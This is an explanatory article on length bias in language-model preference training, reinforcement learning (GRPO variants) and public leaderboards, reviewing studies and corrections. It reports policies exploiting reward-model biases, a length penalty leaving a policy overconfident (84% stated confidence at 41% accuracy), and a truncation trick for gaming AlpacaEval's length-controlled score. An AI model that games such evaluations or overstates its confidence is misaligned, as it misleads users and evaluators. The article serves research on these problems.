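Some evidence suggests that part of the growth in length is worthwhile. Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with the model's usual answers. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens but won 56%. So the simulated raters were responding to more than length, and training for length had improved the answers in some other way. They suspect that the drift penalty was responsible, because repetitive filler would be very unlikely under the starting model and the policy had to add description instead. Without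 the penalty, the length-only policy's answers averaged 167 tokens and its win rate dropped to 53%.

Other evidence points to bias. The preference labels in RLCD did not come from raters, and the longer answer usually won because a model told to be unhelpful tended to write less. The reward model still learned to favor length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so imbalance in the labels can't have been the main cause there. In the data that Zhao and colleagues used, raters preferred the shorter answer in two pairs out of five. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher in 41% of those pairs is making mistakes that the raters did not make.

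Comparing answers that differ only in the feature being tested separates g from b more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues did this for formatting by removing the bold from answers that contained it and asking GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions. It chose the bold version 89.5% of the time. An equivalent test for length would add or cut padding without changing the useful content, though judges would sometimes disagree about what counts as padding. So it is reasonable to think that raters' preference for length is partly legitimate and that reward models exaggerate it, but these studies don't give a trustworthy figure for the legitimate share.

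### Longer reasoning without preference data

Reasoning models get much of their training on problems with checkable answers. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program doesn't score style, so one might expect the length bias to disappear.

Yet when the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, the answers grew steadily longer. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to think. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that some of the growth was an artefact of the training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

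GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the others. The result is called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer, dividing by the answer's length, and then averages over the group.

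Take a group of four answers, two right and two wrong. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. Suppose there is one short and one long answer of each kind:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
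| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, training favors shorter ones. The bias should therefore lengthen answers mostly on questions that the model often gets wrong.

*VL Norm* (2025) explains that dividing by length keeps a few very long answers from dominating each update, because the noise in the training signal grows with answer length.

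Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) dispute this account of the bias in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that although each token in a longer answer gets a smaller push, there are more tokens, so the total push need not shrink. In the table, 1,000 tokens at −0.001 add up to the same −1 as 100 tokens at −0.01. They propose another explanation, based on the token that ends an answer. When an answer is wrong, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point and tends to go on. When an answer is right, stopping there becomes more likely.

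In both explanations, wrong answers drive the growth, but the two suggest different remedies. A lab can remove the division if that is the cause, but if the cause is the end token, the pressure will remain as long as the model keeps getting things wrong, and easier problems would help more than a new formula.

Fatemi and colleagues also used PPO to train a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer got a reward of −0.5. As training went on, the answers grew longer and the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) fell. Their explanation is that, with common settings, the average loss on a failed answer is roughly inversely proportional to its length, so a failure ten times as long has about a tenth of the loss. Better reasoning can't explain the growth, because the model had found no solutions.

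GRPO behaves differently on such problems. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they get the same reward and the advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't push the model toward longer or shorter answers. The drift penalty still applies, and when Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on unsolvable problems, this penalty made the shortest answers collapse in length. The bias toward long wrong answers arises only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

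### Correcting the average

Liu and colleagues proposed a simple correction called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each answer's length. In the example above, a token in a long wrong answer would then get the same push as a token in a short one. They also removed the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard.

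Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using competition mathematics problems. In both runs, answers grew longer while the reward was rising. Once the improvement slowed, answers kept growing with GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On test questions, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy held up. This is good evidence that some of the growth under GRPO was unnecessary, but weaker evidence about the cause, because Liu and colleagues made both changes at once.

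They found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, even though the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where every block of text has the same length, so dividing by it does no harm. If so, researchers had unintentionally been training models with a length bias. The leading commercial labs keep their training code private, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them made the same mistake or, if so, how long they took to notice it.

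Later experiments support the idea that the growth comes from wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer output than one trained only on right answers. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a training run in which right answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average while wrong ones rose to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the length cap. The reward in that run penalised length only when the answer was right, so it did not discourage long wrong answers.

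Hard questions produce both long answers and mistakes, so a difference in length between right and wrong answers is not enough to show a bias. Fatemi and colleagues report that Phi-4, a Microsoft model that does not use long reasoning, averaged 529 tokens when it was right on a set of math problems and 1,107 when it was wrong.

Researchers agree less about how much dividing by length matters overall. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, call its effect under GRPO "not very significant", because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. In a group of eight answers with one right, for example, the right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven wrong ones have −0.38 each, or −2.65 in total. They then tested GSPO, a related algorithm that also divides by length, and found that it made answers shorter. GSPO discards more of the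 signal from wrong answers than from right ones, which leaves a net pressure toward brevity. The result also depended on the training questions, since a model's answers under GSPO shrank with one set and grew when they added harder mathematics.

Changing the average can also create new problems. A popular alternative averages over all the tokens in the group, so each token counts equally. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that longer answers then dominate. If a group has one right answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 1,000, the wrong one gets 91% of the weight. They compared this rule with GRPO's usual one on mathematics and coding, and neither was consistently more accurate. On one set of training problems, one model's best average accuracy was 35.8% with GRPO's rule and 36.0% with equal token weights. Another model's was 49.5% with GRPO's rule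 and 48.8% with equal token weights.

Averaging that gives every token equal weight does not stop answers from growing either. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports on the training of a trillion-parameter model, blames this averaging for "length inertia", its term for answers that kept getting longer regardless of how hard the problem was. When the limit rose from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, answers nearly doubled in length but the reward barely improved. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) also concludes that changing the averaging is not enough to control length. Many labs therefore put an explicit length penalty in the reward.

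### When training makes answers shorter

Training with a checker can shorten output as well as lengthen it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), two models' median answer length fell as they learned to write code. Early in training, the models often produced long, repetitive reasoning and ran out of tokens before writing a program. Shorter answers were more likely to finish, and therefore to earn a reward.

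Training settings with no obvious connection to length can also reverse the trend toward longer answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first trained a small model with several updates per batch of answers, and its answers got shorter while its accuracy fell. When they made one update per batch, the answers grew longer throughout training and accuracy held steady.

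Rewards from a judge seem to lengthen output more reliably than rewards from a checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) tried both on a model that answers questions about sound. With plain GRPO and a reward only for the outcome, answers shrank almost to nothing. With a reward based on rubrics (lists of criteria for good reasoning) and no length penalty, they grew until training became unstable. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) measured the visible answer separately from the reasoning, whose growth a user might notice only on the bill. Without a length penalty, the visible answer grew quickly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which the paper attributes to a reward that favoured longer responses.

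### Is the extra reasoning useful?

Nohara and colleagues trained versions of the same models with different length penalties to see how much reasoning was useful. In many cases accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest when it averaged about 6,600 tokens. Trained without a penalty, it averaged over 12,000 tokens and scored 19.5%, so the 5,000 or more extra tokens did not help someone who asks once and reads one answer.

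Nohara and colleagues had each model answer every question many times and found that its most common answer was right more often as length increased, even where the accuracy of a single attempt was falling. Longer reasoning had moved the model toward the right answer on more problems but made individual attempts more scattered. A customer who pays for many attempts and uses the most common answer could therefore benefit from the extra tokens.

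The same model kept improving with length on the 2025 contest, the hardest of the mathematics tests, rising from 13.3% to 21.5% on single attempts. A lab that tunes its model for the hardest problems would have a good reason to let it write at length, and customers with easier questions might then pay for reasoning they don't need.

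## Can the reward for length be trained out?

If a lab could remove length bias easily and without side effects, leaving it in place would be a choice, as the tolerance hypothesis supposes. But a lab could keep part of the bias for reasons unrelated to revenue if every correction damages the model in some other way.

Researchers have tried penalizing the policy for each token, giving the reward model a separate output for length, subtracting an estimated length effect from its scores, and retraining it on rewritten answers. Most of these corrections are easy to apply, but it is much harder to show that they leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

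### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected reward = reward − p × number of tokens

With g again standing for the length bias per token and b for the real quality per token, the growth in average length becomes

(g + b − p) × s² / β

With the earlier numbers (g = 0.002 and b = 0.001), answers grow by 300 tokens without a penalty. A penalty of 0.002 cancels the bias exactly and leaves 100 tokens of worthwhile growth. At 0.003 answers stop growing, and at 0.004 they are 100 tokens shorter than before training. The lab can see how average length responds to the penalty, but it can't tell which penalty is right without knowing g and b separately.

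In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to keep length out of the reward from the start. They gave the reward model two outputs, or heads, and trained them together to predict raters' choices, while pushing one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. They then discarded the length head and trained the policy on the other. The extra head adds almost no computation to training.

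To compare methods fairly, Chen and colleagues measured policies' scores at each answer length. At equal length, policies trained with the two-headed reward model scored higher than those trained with an ordinary one, even when the ordinary one had a tuned length penalty and a larger search over settings. The length penalty helped, but less than the two-headed model did. Strengthening the drift penalty β also limited length, but it lowered scores and kept the policy close to its starting point.

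Two later attempts to reproduce this advantage failed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, review both and find neither conclusive. In one, a judge model preferred the ordinary policy slightly more often (31% to 28%), but that policy's answers were also longer (261 tokens to 206). In the other, the ODIN policy was worse than the model it started from, so the training run may have gone wrong.

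A lab can also correct the scores of a reward model that it has already trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as a sum:

score = underlying quality + bias that depends only on length

One way to correct for length bias is to average the scores of many answers of about the same length, then subtract that average from the score of each answer of that length. Suppose answers of 1,000 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of 2,000 characters score 2.6. If a 2,000-character answer beats a 1,000-character one by 0.4, the correction takes away the 0.6 difference between the averages, and the shorter answer wins by 0.2.

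Correcting 300,000 scores this way took 30 seconds on a single processor. Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The correction raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, ranging from a gain of 9.2 to a loss of 1.0. A simple penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by 2.2 points on average.

The method assumes that, on average, quality doesn't depend on length. This is equivalent to setting b to zero in the formula above, so the correction also removes any reward that longer answers received for being better.

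Another weakness of the correction is that its averages mix answers to different prompts, while training mostly depends on how answers to the same prompt compare. If a reward model gives high scores to essays and low scores to arithmetic, whatever their length, the correction will wrongly count some of that difference as length bias.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, checked whether this matters in practice. A small model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the answer it scored highest. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but among answers to the same prompt it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones. On mathematics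 problems, the accuracy of one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues had more success with a correction inside the reward model. They compared its internal activations on long and short answers to the same questions, then deleted the direction in which the two groups differed on average. On the mathematics problems, the average correlation within a prompt fell from 0.08 to 0.01, and the accuracy of the picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval, the picks improved for four of the five reward models. The exception had leaned toward shorter answers before the correction.

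### Rewriting answers to isolate length

All these methods depend on a guess about how much of the link between length and reward is bias. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) tried to find out by varying length and content separately. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in 50,000 pairs where the preferred answer was the longer one. Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed the length, for example by adding or cutting filler. Others kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details.

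Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If it switches to B when A is cut to B's length without changing its meaning, then length decided the original choice. Kim and colleagues called a pair length-biased when more than half of such rewrites reversed the ranking, and 47% of pairs met that definition. That figure describes one small reward model's choices on pairs selected because the longer answer had won, so it doesn't measure how often raters are biased.

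They then retrained the reward model on about 412,000 new pairs. In some pairs, the shortened A lost to B, and in others, an original answer beat a version of the same length with worse content.

The policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than those of the policy trained with the old one. The length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a policy would beat a baseline if their answers were equally long, rose from 19% to 37%. The ordinary win rate, which doesn't adjust for length, also rose, from 28% to 33%, which suggests that the shorter answers were better.

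The new reward model itself is less impressive. It correctly ranked 49% of the pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, up from 25%, but guessing would get 50%. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 51%, and its accuracy on the chat questions fell from 72% to 49%. Retraining seems to have removed length as a misleading clue without giving the model much to use instead, which makes the policy's improvement hard to explain. The result also comes from a single small family of models, so other teams would need to reproduce it before a lab could rely on it.

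### Some newer reward models penalise length

Much of the evidence that reward models favour length comes from older or smaller models. A March 2026 study by Fein and colleagues included four newer ones that score near the top of public rankings, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI. The fifth model in the study, built on DeBERTa, dates from 2023.

The experiment used grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer and stay correct. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each problem 100 times, and one right and one wrong answer were kept, averaging 171 and 184 words. Llama then expanded the right answers to an average of 477 words. The reward model had to score the right answer above the wrong one. If length didn't affect its scores, it would succeed equally often with the concise and the verbose version.

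| Reward model | Right answer concise | Right answer verbose | Right answer verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer answers. When the two answers are about equally long, it does no better than chance. It gets 84% right when the correct answer is verbose, but only because it picks the longer text. After Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, its accuracy fell to chance.

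The four newer models do worse when the right answer is verbose. AllenAI's model drops 25 points and scores a wrong answer above a long right one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and suggest that the developers overcorrected.

Llama's rewriting could explain part of the gap, because it may have added mistakes that a good reward model should penalize. But deleting the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models and barely changed their accuracy on concise answers. This suggests that length itself was the main problem.

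Reward models therefore don't always favour length, but the four newer ones don't favour brevity in general either. On RewardBench 2, which covers a broad mix of tasks, the scores of all four still rose with length. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa, although some of the correlation may reflect better content in the longer answers. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction, the three Skywork models slightly favoured longer answers and AllenAI's slightly favoured shorter ones.

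Neither a lab nor outsiders can therefore assume they know whether the lab's reward model favors longer or shorter answers. Open developers have evidently weakened the preference for length, in some settings enough to reverse it, so a lab that wanted a weaker bias could probably get one. The table also shows that a policy trained on some of these reward models could learn to favor short wrong answers over long correct ones.

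### What a length penalty did to accuracy

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported on a policy they had trained with a length penalty, measuring other properties as well as length. They found that correcting one bias pushes the policy toward exploiting another, which they call reward bias substitution.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B from the table above. They trained with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using the reward

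corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, so 100 extra tokens brought a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points. Each setting had four training runs of 600 steps. They then tested the policies' knowledge on MMLU and TriviaQA. MMLU is multiple choice and needs only a letter. TriviaQA has open questions, and here the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be correct.

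| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers, and MMLU scores did not reveal any harm. On TriviaQA, however, the policy trained with λ = 8 was right 41% of the time, while its stated confidence was 84%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The policies trained with no penalty scored about the same as the original model on all these measures, so the penalty caused the damage, not the training in general.

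Lamparth and colleagues think the policy learned to stop hedging. Dropping hedges shortens answers, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores anyway. Fein and colleagues found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right answers lowered the accuracy of their five reward models by an average of 22.6 points.

This explanation of the higher confidence is plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the policy had come to rely more on sounding confident. The explanation also doesn't account for why the policy got more questions wrong. They did test for another possible substitute, giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back, and found no significant change.

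Without a length penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token cap may have limited their growth. With λ = 8, answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the penalty seems to have more than offset the bias. With λ = 4, answers were close to their original length, and the drop in accuracy to 52% was within the margin of error. Four runs are too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy at that setting, and even at λ = 8 the 95% interval for accuracy was wide, from 29% to 52%.

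The experiment shows that length penalties can make models less accurate, and that a standard multiple-choice test can miss the drop in accuracy. It used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it doesn't show that length penalties usually have this effect.

### Why a test on fixed answers can't settle the matter

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking whether its scores still correlate with length and whether it still ranks the better answer higher. But the policy will write new answers, and these depend on the model it started from as well as on the reward.

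The calculation used earlier for length shows why. Suppose the length of the starting model's answers and the confidence they express follow a joint normal distribution with covariance C, a measure of how the two vary together. A reward of g per token then changes average confidence by

g × C / β

even though the reward doesn't mention confidence. Say that length varies by 100 tokens, confidence varies by 10 percentage points, and longer answers tend to hedge more, with a correlation of −0.3. Then C = −0.3 × 100 × 10 = −300. With g = 0.002 and β = 0.1, the reward for length lowers average confidence by 6 points. If the lab removes that reward, the policy will be 6 points more confident than it would have been. A penalty larger than the bias would raise confidence further still.

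If length and confidence are unrelated in another starting model, C is zero and the same correction has no effect on confidence. A test on fixed answers gives identical results for both starting models, because it uses the same reward model, correction and answers. The difference appears only in what the policies write after training.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. They construct four starting models for which every possible test on a fixed set of answers gives the same result, even if the testers know the true quality of each answer. After training, the correction has these effects:

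- With one starting model, quality improves and nothing else shifts.
- With another, quality improves but some other bias changes too.
- With a third, another bias changes and quality falls.
- With the last, quality falls without any such change, because the correction removed something useful.

To tell these outcomes apart, a lab has to train policies with and without the correction and compare their new answers, both for quality and for traits such as confidence and flattery. A version that takes less compute is to use the reward model to pick the best of many answers from an existing policy. Either way, the lab can only find shifts in traits it thought to measure.

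Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference training, many of them aimed at length, and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They sorted the remedies as follows:

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved after training, but too few other traits were measured | 12 |
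| The effect of the remedy on the policy's quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

ODIN and the rewritten pairs of Kim and colleagues are among the twelve. Post-hoc calibration and the method of Fein and colleagues are among the five, both because of new tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran. These counts don't amount to 30 failures. Many of the remedies may work well, since the standard is demanding and most of the works came out before anyone had proposed it. But a lab choosing among them can't tell from the published results which ones do.

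### Could a lab have an honest reason to leave some bias in?

The reward for length could be trained out, but a correction that treats all of it as bias will also penalise longer answers that are better. Bu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, tested a two-headed reward model and a dataset balanced for length on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer. Both remedies more than doubled the reward model's error rate on those prompts. An engineer who saw that result, or the fall in TriviaQA accuracy, could reasonably decide to accept somewhat wordy answers.

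That is a reason to correct for length cautiously, but a weak reason not to correct at all. Bu and colleagues also built a reward model that keeps a length head but learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the resulting policy won 37% and lost 28% against the uncorrected one, and its answers were shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. This was a single run with few other traits measured, but it suggests that a lab can vary the reward for length by prompt instead of keeping or removing it everywhere. Cutting the plainest padding, such as "Great question!", also seems unlikely to make a model's factual answers worse.

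Cost is also a weak excuse for not removing the reward for length. Subtracting a length effect takes seconds. The expensive part is training policies with and without the correction and checking what else has changed. Lamparth and colleagues did this for a small model on single rented graphics processors. Doing it for a leading commercial model would cost far more, but a lab that sells one has reason to test changes to its training anyway.

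A persistent length bias is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a lab that cared only about quality might keep some of it. It would be much stronger evidence if a lab had found a correction that shortened answers with no measurable loss of quality and decided not to use it.

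## Do length-controlled evaluations stop verbose models from winning?

Even a lab that doesn't charge per token can profit from long answers, because public rankings help sell models. If voters or automatic judges favour longer answers, a wordier model will rank higher and attract more customers. Since 2024, the people who run the main rankings have adjusted scores for length. This removes much of the advantage, but it can also lower the scores of answers that are longer because they are better.

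### How a ranking becomes a training target

The best-known ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now a company called Arena (formerly LMArena). As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes it, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names.

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which labs also use for reward models. The formula assigns each model a single strength, and the gap between two models' strengths gives the predicted chance that one beats the other. On the chess-style scale these rankings use, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

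Suppose a model's extra length wins it 55% of votes against equally good rivals. That is worth

400 × log₁₀(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 35 points

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the ranking, shows about 36 points between first place and 25th on 22 October 2026. Those scores already include an adjustment for style, but they show how close the leading models are. A slight bias could move one of them many places in the ranking.

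The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment now depend on Chatbot Arena scores. When LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025, one of its investors called its data "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products". The company earns its money by selling evaluations to labs and other businesses, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena's policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also lets a lab test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and has Arena share conversation data with the lab to help it improve them.

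Voters' preference for length can therefore affect which version of a model a lab releases, even if nobody at the lab thinks about length. If four versions are equally good but one writes longer answers, that one will tend to score highest, and the lab may release it for that reason.

At least one lab has tuned a model for these votes. In April 2025, LMArena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Length influences Arena's votes more than any other style feature the site has measured, so optimising for the votes is likely to make answers somewhat longer, though the statement doesn't show that Meta aimed for this.

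This pressure is commercial, but it is unrelated to per-token billing. It would affect a lab that sells only subscriptions, or one that gives its models away to build a reputation.

### How far a wordy model can climb

AlpacaEval is a cheaper ranking that uses a model as the judge. For each of 805 instructions of the kind people give chatbots, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

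The developers originally left length alone because human raters had shown similar biases on the same data. Once AlpacaEval had become a public leaderboard, though, model builders could exploit the judge's bias. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easy this was by adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for either as much detail as possible or the most concise answer that still had all the necessary information. They then repeated the comparison with their correction for length:

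| Model | Raw win rate: concise | Standard | Verbose | Controlled: concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23% | 50% | 64% | 42% | 50% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14% | 18% | 25% | 23% | 24% | 23% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9% | 16% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 30% |

Without length control, changing one sentence in the prompt about how much to write can move GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 GPT-4 score about the same under the standard prompt, but Claude 2.1 scores much higher if it is prompted to write at length and GPT-4 is not.

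Human voters also favour length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes by users of the company's chat application, who occasionally compare two answers during a conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (Users could also declare a tie.) These are raw averages, so part of the gap may be because better models write more.

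### Setting the length term to zero

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

- model term = θₘ − θ_b
- length term = φ × tanh((model's length − baseline's length) / s)
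- instruction term = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the difference in overall strength between the model and the baseline. In the second term, φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference when it compares this model with the baseline, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. In the third term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values account for some models handling such instructions better than others.

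Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, predict the result for each instruction and average:

controlled win rate = average over x of logistic(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

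In an example with invented numbers, a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4. Its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1, so the length term is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. The evaluation has only two instructions, a recipe that suits the model and a coding question that doesn't.

| | Recipe | Coding question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 | |
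| Length term | +0.76 | +0.76 | |
| Instruction term | +0.30 | −0.30 | |
| Predicted win rate | 66% | 52% | 59% |
| Predicted win rate at equal length | 48% | 33% | 40% |

The model seems to beat the baseline, but the regression predicts that it would lose if the two wrote equally long answers.

On the real leaderboard, the correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's 41-point swing to about 10 points. It almost eliminated Mixtral's swing but left Claude 2.1 with a 12-point gain from writing more. Some of that gain could be legitimate, because trying to give more detail may improve a model's answers.

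The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human votes. The Spearman rank correlation between its ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for that improvement was 0.07, so it could be luck. Arena's ranking had no correction for length at the time, so closer agreement with it doesn't prove that the new score is free of length bias. The improvement may only mean that GPT-4 overvalued length more than Arena's visitors did. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 favored longer answers more strongly than Arena's visitors did in the preference data.

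Under length control, the June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. Snorkel's preference-tuned version of the open model Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell 8 places. Dubois and colleagues note that the biggest losses were among open models with preference training, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the judge's bias. Billing is an unlikely explanation for these models, because a developer who gives a model away earns nothing from the tokens other people generate with it. The developers may not have been chasing the leaderboard either, since ordinary preference training can lengthen answers unintentionally.

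### Gaming the correction

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. Someone could truncate a model's answers to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The losses are then concentrated among the very short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

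To prevent this, they added a small penalty on φ, so the regression attributes results to the model's strength first and to length only when strength alone doesn't fit the data. The cheat then scored 12.2%, and the scores of models that didn't use it hardly changed. Another correction averages a model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate where it wrote less. That correction was much easier to game, and the same trick raised the resulting score by 41 points.

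The formula implies that the penalty can leave a verbose model with much of its unfair advantage. Suppose a model writes exactly 300 characters more than the baseline on every instruction. Because its length term never varies, the regression can't separate a preference for its length from a preference for the model, and the penalty favors attributing the preference to the model. Real models' length differences vary more, which limits the problem, but the method corrects best for a model whose answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter.

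### Style control on the Arena

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes in *Does style matter?* (August 2024). It added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature has one coefficient for all models, so the correction still applies to a model that is always wordy, which might not be the case on AlpacaEval.

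Each feature is a proportional difference, which LMSYS then rescaled:

(A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length)

A 20-token difference in length counts as 0.02 on this measure when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but as 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If the rescaled features have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of votes. The correction moved some models a long way:

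| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for 6th moved to 4th, 11th and 18th. On the harder prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first throughout, so its position evidently didn't depend on these features.

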